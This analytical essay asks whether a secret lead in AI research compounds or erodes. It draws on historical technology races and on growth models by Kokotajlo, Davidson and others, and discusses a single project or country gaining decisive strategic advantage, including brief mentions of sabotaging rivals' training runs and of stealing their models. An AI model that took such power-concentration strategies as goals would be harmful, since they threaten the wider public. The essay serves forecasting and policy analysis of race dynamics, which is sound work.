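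In 2014, in KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Christiano responded to another participant's example of a project with a billion-dollar budget. He said that even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, it would have only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. AI spending has grown since then, and a company that spends $50 billion a year would need a 200-fold rise to reach the same modest fraction.

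He added that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. The risk of seizure would be a strong check on a visible lead, but a government is unlikely to seize an advantage it doesn't know about.

Christiano made an exception for very fast changes. If research ability went abruptly from a small part of the economy to the most valuable thing in it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90%. He thought this was unlikely, and otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His argument therefore depends on progress being smooth, and is much weaker if a small improvement can turn a nearly useless AI researcher into one that can run a laboratory.

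### Bostrom's table of lags

Bostrom examined the same question using past races. A table in *Superintelligence* lists when various countries first had nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and space rockets. The gaps between the two superpowers are short. Both put a person into space in 1961. The longest gap is for missiles whose warheads can strike separate targets, which the United States had in 1970 and the Soviet Union in 1975. Other countries took far longer. China first launched an astronaut in 2003, 42 years after the first flights.

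These dates support the view that leads erode, at least against the closest rival. Bostrom concluded from them that the outcome depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition together, since the usual lag is a few years at most. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will make the transition alone, even with a lead of only a few months. A transition of months or years could produce either result.

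### Two secrets in cryptography

Bombs and rockets are conspicuous, and rivals usually knew what they were trying to match. Two discoveries that governments hid completely are a closer comparison to a laboratory's private methods.

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to do it. In November 1973 his new colleague Clifford Cocks heard about the problem and found a method, by his own account in about half an hour. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found another in 1974.

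GCHQ kept the work secret, but outsiders soon rediscovered all of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a close relative of Cocks's method in the spring of 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks. Ralph Merkle, a student in California, had been working independently towards the same goal since 1974. Unlike bomb designers after Hiroshima, none of them had public proof that it could be done. GCHQ made little use of its discovery in the meantime and did not acknowledge it until December 1997, twenty years after losing its lead.

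The other secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. To break a cipher with this technique, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the outputs differ, which gradually reveals the key. IBM researchers knew the technique by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, and they built the cipher to resist it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, also knew the technique and wanted it kept quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that his team had known about it for two decades.

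Outsiders took about sixteen years to find this idea, although they had a strong clue. The cipher was public from the mid-1970s, and its number tables followed rules that IBM would not explain. The tables were a defence against an attack that outsiders had not thought of, but many people suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

The number of people working on each problem may explain some of the difference. The growth of computer networks made it obvious that strangers would need to communicate securely, whereas few people outside governments broke ciphers for a living. Two cases support only a guess, but they suggest that the time to rediscovery depends on how many capable outsiders are working on the problem. They also show that outsiders can take as long as sixteen years to rediscover an idea that fits in one paper.

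### Stealth aircraft and jet engines

The central theory behind stealth aircraft was public from the start. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, recounts that Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet radar institute, published an improved theory of how objects scatter radar waves. The theory reached American aircraft designers through a United States Air Force programme that translated Soviet technical papers.

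The American stealth programme began in 1974 and aimed to reduce the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft to a tenth of what it had been. Detection distance varies as the fourth root of the radar cross-section, a measure of how large an object appears to radar, so the designers had to reduce the cross-section ten-thousandfold. By 1975 the Soviets knew about the programme from American trade magazines. The Pentagon raised it to the highest level of secrecy in 1976 and did not acknowledge the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, until November 1988, five years after deployment.

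Rivals thus had the theory and knew that the Americans were using it. Even so, Russia did not fly a prototype stealth fighter until January 2010, nearly three decades after the F-117 first flew in 1981, and China followed a year later. In 2019, The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* still judged China's industrial base to be behind in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software.

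Westwick attributes much of the delay to manufacturing. Workers had to shape panels to unprecedented tolerances and apply radar-absorbing materials that changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced aircraft division, used to say that the Soviets could not have built an earlier spy plane even from its blueprints, because they did not know how to cut, shape and weld the titanium. Lack of money also explains part of the thirty-year delay. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and for years afterwards Russia had little to spend on new fighters.

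Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue from such cases in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that imitating a rival's weapons saves much less time and money than it did a century ago. Information travels more easily now, but weapons have become much more complex. Scholars of international relations often assume that a country that is behind has an advantage because it can use its rivals' research for free. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was truer in the early 1900s. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship with an all-big-gun design, entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship less than three years later.

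Imitation is difficult because so many small things can go wrong. The Gillis, writing in War on the Rocks, give the example of software with 5.9 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, a million lines contain 5,900 defects. A modern fighter has millions of lines, and a single subtle fault may ruin a mission. An imitator with the design but not the experience has to find many of these faults again.

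Jet engines fit the same pattern. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) notes that spies can easily steal blueprints but have more trouble stealing metallurgy and production processes. After 25 years of work, China had still not matched an engine design from the 1970s, and its newest fighter appeared to rely on Russian engines. China showed the same fighter with Chinese engines in 2021, so this lead has been eroding too, but over decades.

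A lead can also lose its value without anyone copying it, because a rival who cannot build the technology may still learn to counter it. The Gillis note that better radar and signal processing have removed some of the advantage of early stealth aircraft.

### What the record leaves out

A list of catch-up times includes only leads that someone is known to have matched. The Byzantine navy used an incendiary weapon called Greek fire from the seventh century, and historians still do not know the recipe. Because nobody demonstrably matched it, it has no catch-up time and is left out of any average. The list also omits leads whose existence is still secret. A list compiled in 1985 would have omitted both cryptographic cases, because outsiders did not yet know that GCHQ had been first or that IBM had a hidden technique.

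In Bostrom's races, both superpowers also knew they were racing and spent heavily to win. A rival might not make that effort against a lead it doesn't know about. The famous examples have some bias toward long leads, since people write about stealth and jet engines because those leads lasted so long. On balance, though, the missing cases are mostly long leads, and the typical secret lead has probably lasted longer than the famous examples suggest.

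### Ideas, know-how and AI research

The cases suggest, as a rough rule, that a lead based on an idea can vanish as soon as one outsider has the same idea, which may take three years or sixteen. But when the lead comes from accumulated know-how and industrial capacity, it usually shrinks slowly, even if rivals understand the principle or have stolen the drawings. The Soviet atomic bomb fits this rule, since the Soviets had a detailed design years before they had the plutonium to build it.

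Part of an AI research lead consists of ideas, such as a better way to train a model, that a researcher could easily explain in conversation. Lyall's *State of AI in 2026* reports that the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka think such ideas diffuse quickly and that computing power, budgets and execution separate the winners. Other parts are harder to copy. Keeping a training run going across tens of thousands of processors takes the kind of experience the Gillis describe, and the processors themselves are extremely difficult to make. Even so, the lead has changed hands. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, insiders largely agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the areas that mattered, after three years in which OpenAI had mostly led unchallenged.

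Thousands of people work on AI, so its ideas should be easier to rediscover than differential cryptanalysis was. But researchers can confirm many AI ideas only through large experiments, and few outsiders have the computing power to run them. If the main companies stopped publishing, only a few hundred people, all working for direct competitors, might be able to rediscover a company's method.

Stealing an AI model also gives a thief more than stealing the design of a jet engine. Someone who steals an engine's drawings still has to learn to make it, whereas someone who copies a trained model's file has the finished product. Automating research could make know-how possible to copy as well. Lockheed's experience lay in the skill of its machinists, which a spy could not copy. In a laboratory where AI agents run the experiments and fix the faults, much of the equivalent experience would be in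 the models, the code and the logs. A rival that obtained these files would get the agents as well as their results, though it would still need enough processors to run them.

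## The case that a lead in AI research compounds

People who expect secret leads to compound think that bombs and stealth aircraft are a poor guide, because automated AI researchers can help design their successors, unlike bombs or aircraft. Soviet physicists working on the bomb were chasing people who worked at about the same speed. If a laboratory were chasing a competitor with better AI researchers, the competitor's work might keep getting faster.

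The second laboratory also has AI researchers, so the leader can increase its lead only if it keeps some of the benefit to itself. The case for compounding therefore depends on what happens when knowledge stops spreading.

### Why the leading country is not further ahead

In 2013, five years after his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked why the world's leading country was not already far ahead of the others. Knowledge helps people discover more, so the country that knows the most should make discoveries fastest and increase its lead every year.

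He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year at the time and Australia's by about 3%, and he attributed the difference to China cheaply importing what other countries had already learned. By contrast, he said, useful mutations in our ancestors could not spread to chimpanzees, so our ancestors' lead kept growing.

Some human societies have been almost as isolated. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) studied societies that had no technological contact with one another, such as those separated by rising seas at the end of the last ice age. The ones that started with more people developed technology faster. They had more potential inventors, and each society had only its own inventions to build on.

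A company that hides its research is trying to isolate its rivals in a similar way. But Kremer also points out that once technology can spread between countries, even after a very long delay, a large population no longer gives a country faster progress. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer, because it could use inventions from everywhere. A company whose secrets leaked slowly could not expect its lead to grow forever, though the lead might become large before the leaks stopped its growth.

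Yudkowsky described the conditions in which a single AI project would be most likely to compound its lead. There would be only a few leading projects, and they would publish little. Their AI systems would be so different that an improvement to one would be useless to another. The first project to reach self-sustaining improvement would get there through an idea that nobody else had. Since progress would be fastest near the end, even a rival seven days behind might be too late.

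He thought this outcome more likely than one in which many similar AI systems traded improvements, mainly because he expected each improvement to bring large further gains. But he took Hanson's view more seriously after noticing that chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code. One of his conditions has not held so far, because the leading language models are all variations on the transformer, so a training method that works for one company will often work for another.

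### How a hoarder gets ahead

Unlike an isolated society, a secretive company can still read what everyone else publishes. Kokotajlo built his 2019 model around this asymmetry, in response to people who thought a project could dominate the world only by first out-inventing everyone else combined.

In the model, each project finds ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. A project can use only the published ideas and its own hoard, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most usable ideas, however many the others publish.

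Suppose a leading project finds 60 ideas a year, nine rivals find 40 each, and all ten keep their ideas secret. The rest of the world publishes 600 a year. After five years, the leader can use 3,300 new ideas, of which 3,000 are public and 300 are its own. Each rival can use 3,200. The leader has found only about 6% of the new ideas, but it can use more of them than anyone else, and its advantage over each rival grows by 20 ideas a year.

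An advantage of 100 ideas in 3,200 is small. Kokotajlo expected it to grow much faster once ideas also sped up research. In a later version of the model, each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If two projects hoard everything, start with 120 and 100 ideas, and grow their hoards by half each year, they will have 270 and 225 ideas after two years. The difference grows from 20 to 45, but the leader still has 1.2 times as many ideas. New public ideas would lower that ratio, since both projects would gain the same number. For the capability gap to grow as a ratio, the rate of discovery has to rise more than in proportion to the number of ideas.

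Kokotajlo later withdrew his claim that hoarding ideas would lengthen a lead measured in months, but the model still explains how a project can have more ideas than any other project even if others found most of them.

The nine rivals could overtake the leader by pooling the ideas they had kept secret, which would give them 4,800 usable ideas to the leader's 3,300. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form, because he believed AI progress depended on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would really be another project, and could itself become dominant.

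Hoarding also costs money. Christiano objected that companies license their technology because the income pays for more research, so a company that refused to sell would fall behind. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. Investors might be less patient if AI were making the economy boom, since they would soon be poorer than people who had backed companies with something to sell. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the boom to pay for a secret project, and a company could do so by selling products but not the methods behind them.

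### Leaks at human speed

Kokotajlo assumed that AI would make the future resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much. A spy would still have to get a job at the right company and win people's trust, and the company would still be a human institution using much the same internet.

If research runs ten times faster and a secret still takes three years to get out, the leader makes 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace before anyone else learns of it. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead had often been enough for military dominance since the Industrial Revolution. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

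England tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution, with laws against exporting its new technology. The laws failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy is much leakier than an AI project. An AI project also needs to keep its secrets for only a few years, whereas England would have needed to keep its secrets for decades.

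### Growth that keeps accelerating

Tom Davidson looks to whole economies for an example of growth in which the ratio between leader and rival widens. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an article for the research organisation Forethought, he asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant, so a country with eight times the output of another will still have eight times as much a century later.

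Davidson thinks AI could change this once it can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. The growth rate would itself keep rising, although he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to cause a large acceleration. He illustrates the idea with a formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

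Y₀ is the economy's initial size, Y(t) is its size at time t, and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is always k times the current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Let k be 1, and let the leader start at 1 and the rival at 0.8. At t = 0.75, the leader's size is 1 / (1 − 0.75), or 4. The rival's is 0.8 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.

| Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio with accelerating growth | Ratio with equal exponential growth |
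|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 | 1.25 |

The two economies follow the same rule and differ only in their starting points. The ratio between them takes until t = 0.75 to reach 2, then triples in the next 0.2 units of time, so a leader whose secrets got out halfway through would lose most of the benefit.

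The formula makes the leader infinitely large at t = 1, so it must stop holding before then, when resources run out or technology reaches its limits. But economies can diverge without growing at impossible rates. *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (Romer, 1986) models countries where knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates but cannot grow faster than a fixed maximum rate. If the countries share neither goods nor knowledge, the larger one always grows faster, and the ratio between them keeps rising even as both growth rates approach the maximum.

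Romer also found that countries could diverge even when some knowledge crossed borders, as long as it did more good at home than abroad. He warned against taking this version too literally. As evidence that growth can accelerate, he cited output per hour in the world's most productive country, which rose by 0.5% a year in Britain from 1785 to 1820, by 1.4% there from 1820 to 1890, and by 2.3% in the United States from 1890 to 1979. This acceleration took two centuries and happened while knowledge was crossing borders, so it is weak evidence that a leader would keep pulling ahead.

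### Trade, supply chains and copying

The first of Davidson's several objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so the relevant size is that of a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

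Davidson thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would raise the United States' share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this setback, because an economy that doubled every year, or eventually every week, would soon make up the loss. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

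Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model's performance improved with more computing time per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competition among American AI companies would make copying harder to stop, because they would want to sell their services abroad. If their AI systems showed German workers how to build new robots in existing German factories, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany.

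He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to block diffusion. He doubts that the United States would normally do this, since it would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales and shut out friendly democracies. A small group that had seized power might do it, as might an American-led bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, and he sees the export controls on AI chips as a first step. Anthropic has argued for something similar, urging the United States and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

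Kokotajlo thought Davidson was overestimating diffusion. In comments on the LessWrong forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he repeated that people copy at human speed. He added that spies would have nobody to recruit once AI systems did the research, because hardly any humans would know the important secrets. Davidson agreed about the spies but thought most technology spreads through sales and publication. He also expected copying to speed up along with invention. If AI can design a new product a hundred times faster, it should be able to copy one a hundred times faster too, since a copier starts with more clues.

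They were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had in mind people without comparable AI, and he accepted that a country with equally good AI could copy almost as fast as the leader invented. The dispute then became about how far behind the follower's AI would be. Kokotajlo took an estimate from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. In it, when the leader's research is running at a hundred times normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse at research than the best humans. But the scenario assumes very rapid acceleration, so it cannot show that six months would be such a large gap in reality. If progress is slower, a competitor six months behind will have AI almost as good as the leader's and can use it to copy. The argument from human speed is therefore weakest when applied to the leader's closest competitors.

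### How a laboratory differs from a country

An AI laboratory's feedback loop can be much shorter than a national economy's because it can run through software alone, without mines, factories or power stations. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, AI will probably automate this software loop first and chip production last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. This is usually called a *software intelligence explosion*.

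Applying the formula to a laboratory means treating Y as the amount of useful research it can do and k as how strongly better AI speeds up further research. k might not stay constant, so research might accelerate for a while and then slow down.

Trade is less of an obstacle for a laboratory than for a country. A laboratory depends on other companies for chips, but once it has them, it can do months of research without selling the results. It can stay ahead of each competitor with less than half of the world's research capacity, although its competitors could overtake it by pooling their work.

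Davidson also expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country. A company's managers can refuse any sale that would help a rival, whereas a government has to restrain many businesses that compete with one another. A company can also hide its research much more easily than a country can hide an economic boom.

A company could have a large research lead and still be far from economic dominance, which would be much harder to achieve. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasted another nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. At first he thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital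 to double about once a year. He later thought it more plausible if the company had already been through a software intelligence explosion.

Secrecy would also deprive the company of some benefits of being ahead. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that a project known to be in the lead attracts talent and investment more easily. Davidson suggests that a company with far better demonstrations than its rivals could raise enough money to buy most of the world's AI chips. But a convincing demonstration also shows rivals what is possible, as the o1 announcement did.

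## Why a lead can grow in capability but not in months

In his 2019 argument for hoarding, Kokotajlo measured a project's lead by the number of ideas it had hidden, then treated that number as a length of time. But a project can hide more ideas every year while its lead in months shrinks, because a rival that works faster needs less time to find them.

His two cars, which stay three seconds apart as they speed up, represent a world where every project hides everything it finds. Real projects learn a great deal from outside, so he added a tailwind that pushes both cars equally. If the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public sources, the tailwind supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but both are soon going so much faster that the second car covers it in far less time.

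### A rival on the same path

The cars without the wind are the easiest case to work out. Let C(t) be the leader's capability in month t, and suppose the rival follows exactly the same path L months later. The capability gap is then

R(t) = C(t) / C(t − L)

which is the factor by which the leader has improved over the past L months. The lead in months is always L.

If capability doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead is always L/D doublings ahead, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays at 2^(L/D). If growth accelerates, L months contain more and more doublings, and the ratio rises. In Davidson's formula, for example, the ratio between the two economies rose from 1.25 to 6 while the smaller one stayed exactly a quarter of a time unit behind the larger.

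Automation might change the pace more abruptly. Suppose capability has been doubling every 6 months and the leader is 3 months ahead. The leader is then 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as capable as the rival. The leader automates its research, and its capability starts to double every 1.5 months. The rival reaches the same level 3 months later, automates too, and speeds up by the same amount.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's advantage in doublings | Capability ratio | Lead in months |
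|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

During the first three months, the leader completes two doublings and the rival completes half of one. After that they improve at the same rate, so the ratio stops growing at 4.

The lead never gets longer in months, though people at the time might easily think it has. In month 3 the rival is two doublings behind, and it will need only three months to complete them because it is about to become four times faster. A simple projection from its past pace of six months per doubling would put it a year behind.

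The ratio widens because the rival has to reach the leader's level before it gets the speed-up. If a supplier sold automated researchers to both on the same day, both would immediately start doubling every 1.5 months. The ratio would stay at 1.41, and the rival would trail by about three weeks, the time it takes to grow by half a doubling.

A fixed number of months therefore contains more progress as research accelerates. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is currently worth about as much as seeing public information from 2.5 months in the future. The guess is about knowledge that helps make AI go well rather than knowledge needed to build a better model, so it doesn't measure any company's lead. But Buck adds that two months could contain far more information during an intelligence explosion, and that being two months behind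 might then make much of an outsider's research irrelevant.

### When everyone speeds up together

A speedup that everyone shares shortens a lead in months without reducing the lead in capability. Suppose the leader has a hidden stock of ideas that its rival would need 12 months to find at the current pace. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rival can find the same ideas in 1.2 months. The leader can still do everything the rival can't, but it would need ten times as many hidden ideas to be 12 months ahead again.

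Keeping a lead the same length as research speeds up is very hard for a project that gets most of its ideas from outside. Say two projects each gain 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public and 10 their own, and the leader has another 300 hidden away, which gives it a three-year lead. At ten times the pace, each project gains 1,000 ideas a year, so 300 ideas are worth less than four months. A three-year lead now takes 3,000 hidden ideas, and the leader would need at least 27 years to find the other 2,700, because it finds only 100 a year itself. Kokotajlo said that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

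A lead can also shrink in months when neither side's AI is improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The capability gap between them stays the same. If the country behind broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it broke the agreement after two years of installing chips, it would need only 5.7 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them, because a country with more chips can make the same progress in less time.

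### When progress reaches a ceiling

Both kinds of lead disappear if capability stops rising. In the automation example, suppose capability cannot exceed 64 times the leader's level in month 0. The leader reaches that limit in month 9, when the rival is at 16. The rival reaches 32 halfway through month 11 and 64 at the end of month 12, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 1 in three months. Sytsma also finds that economies return to parity in a "scaling wall" scenario, where every advantage decays quickly.

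The leader could do a lot in three months as the only one with top-level AI. In the exchange over whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much. Davidson thought that once a software intelligence explosion ended, the countries behind would get AI about as good as the leader's and might have years to catch up in robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to overlap with the software one, and thought the leader might already have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time the others had equally good AI.

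Whether there is a ceiling depends partly on what one measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose spending on computing grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, but the first developer's effective computing power always grows faster. They prove that the difference between the two developers' scores still shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. On a measure with no limit, the difference generally persists or grows, except when the measure rises very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

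The difference between the two developers' models will therefore shrink for an engineer who wants correct code on tasks of a few hours, since no model can score above 100%, but it will persist for one who wants AI to take on ever longer tasks. Test scores can also understate the difference. Models that are right 99% and 99.99% of the time are less than one percentage point apart, but the weaker one makes a hundred times as many mistakes.

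The amount of research an AI staff can do has no obvious upper limit, though the efficiency of training methods might have one. And the proof is about the very long run, so a gap that eventually closes could widen for years first.

### Adding leaks

In the same-path example, the rival learned nothing from the leader. A simple equation adds leaks. Let G be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio, so that G is 0 when the two are equal and 0.69 when the leader is twice as capable. Then

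dG/dt = (a − d)G

where dG/dt is the rate at which G changes. The number *a* is self-reinforcement, the proportional rate at which the gap would grow if nothing leaked. The number *d* is the leak rate, the proportional rate at which leaks alone would shrink it. The gap widens only if *a* exceeds *d*.

*d* is easier to think about as a half-life. If leaks alone would halve G in H months, then *d* is ln 2 / H, or about 0.69 / H. A half-life of 12 months gives a *d* of 0.058 per month, and a half-life of 6 months gives 0.116. Because G is a logarithm, halving it means taking the square root of the capability ratio, so a leader that was four times as capable would be twice as capable after one half-life and 1.41 times as capable after two.

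For a rival on the same path, *a* is the rate at which progress is getting faster. If the lead is short, the gap, G, is roughly the growth rate, g, times the lead in months, L, so if g rises by 5% a month while L stays the same, G also rises by 5% a month. With steady exponential growth, *a* is zero, and any leak makes the gap shrink. If the pace of progress doubles every 12 months, *a* is 0.058, and the gap widens only if secrets have a half-life of more than 12 months.

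The lead in months, L, is roughly G / g. G changes at the rate *a* − *d* and g grows at the rate *a*, so the acceleration cancels out and L changes at the rate (*a* − *d*) − *a* = −*d*. Faster progress can widen the capability gap, but the lead in months shrinks at the leak rate no matter how fast progress is.

The next table also starts with capability doubling every 6 months and a lead of 3 months. This time the pace rises smoothly and doubles every year, so after 24 months capability is doubling every 1.5 months.

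| Half-life of secrets | d per month | Lead after 24 months | Capability ratio after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 0 | 3 months | 4 |
| 24 months | 0.029 | 1.5 months | 2 |
| 12 months | 0.058 | 3 weeks | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 0.116 | 6 days | 1.09 |

With a half-life of 24 months, the ratio rises from 1.41 to 2 while the lead falls from 3 months to 1.5. People could reasonably disagree about whether this leader is pulling away.

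The half-life should cover only what the rival gets from the leader, through theft, staff moves, publication or studying the leader's products. The rival's own research is already in the example, so counting its rediscoveries as leaks would count them twice. Rediscovery still limits how much a leak can help. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use "shelf life" to mean how long an insight stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else finds it. They estimate that this can take from weeks to years. A rival that steals a training method after its shelf life has ended gains almost nothing.

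*d* could also change over time. Kokotajlo expected spies to keep working at human speed, which would hold *d* roughly steady. But a rival could also use its own AI to break into the leader's computers, and that AI would be improving too. If leaks sped up as much as research did, the lead in months would shrink faster and faster.

Sytsma's fuller model of two economies includes an equation of this kind, with a single number, λ, in place of *a* − *d*. A λ of −0.14 per year gives the technology gap a half-life of about five years. The simulations try values from −0.30 to 0.50. The negative values have some basis in history, because economists commonly assume that the results of research and development lose about 15% of their value a year.

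The positive end has no precedent, and Sytsma builds it from assumptions. Software progress has recently added about 1.4 a year to the logarithm of effective computing power. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this four times as fast, but only for the leader, that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives diffusion. Multiplying the extra progress, 3 × 1.4, by these two fractions gives about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. This is the amount that G would gain in a year, and it equals λ only when G is 1, which means the leader is 2.7 times as capable. It is best treated as a rough guess at how strong the feedback could be.

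In the equation, the gap grows forever when *a* exceeds *d*. But Sytsma notes that catch-up might intensify as the gap widens, perhaps because a rival that is far behind tries harder to copy. The gap would then settle at a finite, though possibly very large, size.

### What could lengthen the lead in months

The lead in months grows only if the rival moves along the path more slowly than the leader did, not just if it starts later.

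More computing power is the most obvious way for a leader to achieve this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have made a given amount of computing about three times as effective each year, while developers have increased the computing used to train leading models about fivefold a year. A leader that kept up both rates would multiply its effective computing power by 15 a year. A rival that started level and received every new algorithm at once, but never added a processor, would multiply its own by only 3. It would need about two and a half years to match the leader's first year of progress, so it would be a year and a half behind after one year and almost three years behind after two. On a test with a maximum score, the rival's score would eventually catch up with the leader's even as the rival fell further behind in years.

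Governments can also deny a rival the inputs it needs, for example by restricting the sale of chips. In Gan's main example, the follower is where the leader was six months ago and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because diffusion slows as there is less left to copy. It would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not estimates of any real country's position. But the example illustrates how much of a lead can come from having more chips. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

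The leader could also hinder its rivals directly by sabotaging their training runs or hiring away their researchers. Kokotajlo mentions that big companies often lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to enter their industry. A rival that loses two months of work falls two months further behind, which would matter much more if progress were faster than it is now. If capability doubled every 1.5 months, a two-month interruption would take the leader from 4 times its rival's capability to 10 times.

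### Whether months are the right measure

One objection is that the length of a lead in months may not matter. A country with much better weapons than its enemy can win a war whether the enemy is ten weeks or ten years behind. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate should depend on a lead in ideas instead of a lead in time.

Kokotajlo said it might, and that his model had been clumsy. He had tied dominance to a lead in time, then assumed that the lead needed would shrink as technology sped up, from 30 years to 3 at ten times the pace. He thought it would be better to tie dominance to a lead in ideas from the start.

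The 2019 argument still fails if the lead is counted in ideas, though that measure is tidier. A project that begins with a three-year lead has three years' worth of ideas at the old pace. Under Kokotajlo's assumption, it needs thirty years' worth, so it still has to increase its private stock of ideas tenfold while most of its progress comes from discoveries that its rivals can also use.

The reply is much stronger when the leader makes most of its own progress. The automated laboratory went from 1.41 to 4 times its rival's capability, but its lead in time did not grow. Davidson estimated that with more extreme acceleration, in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would amount to roughly a millionfold difference in effective computing power. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much more capable. Kokotajlo thought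 that six months at a hundred times the normal pace was like a 50-year lead in military technology. Both figures assume far more acceleration than the rough doubling METR has estimated at Anthropic.

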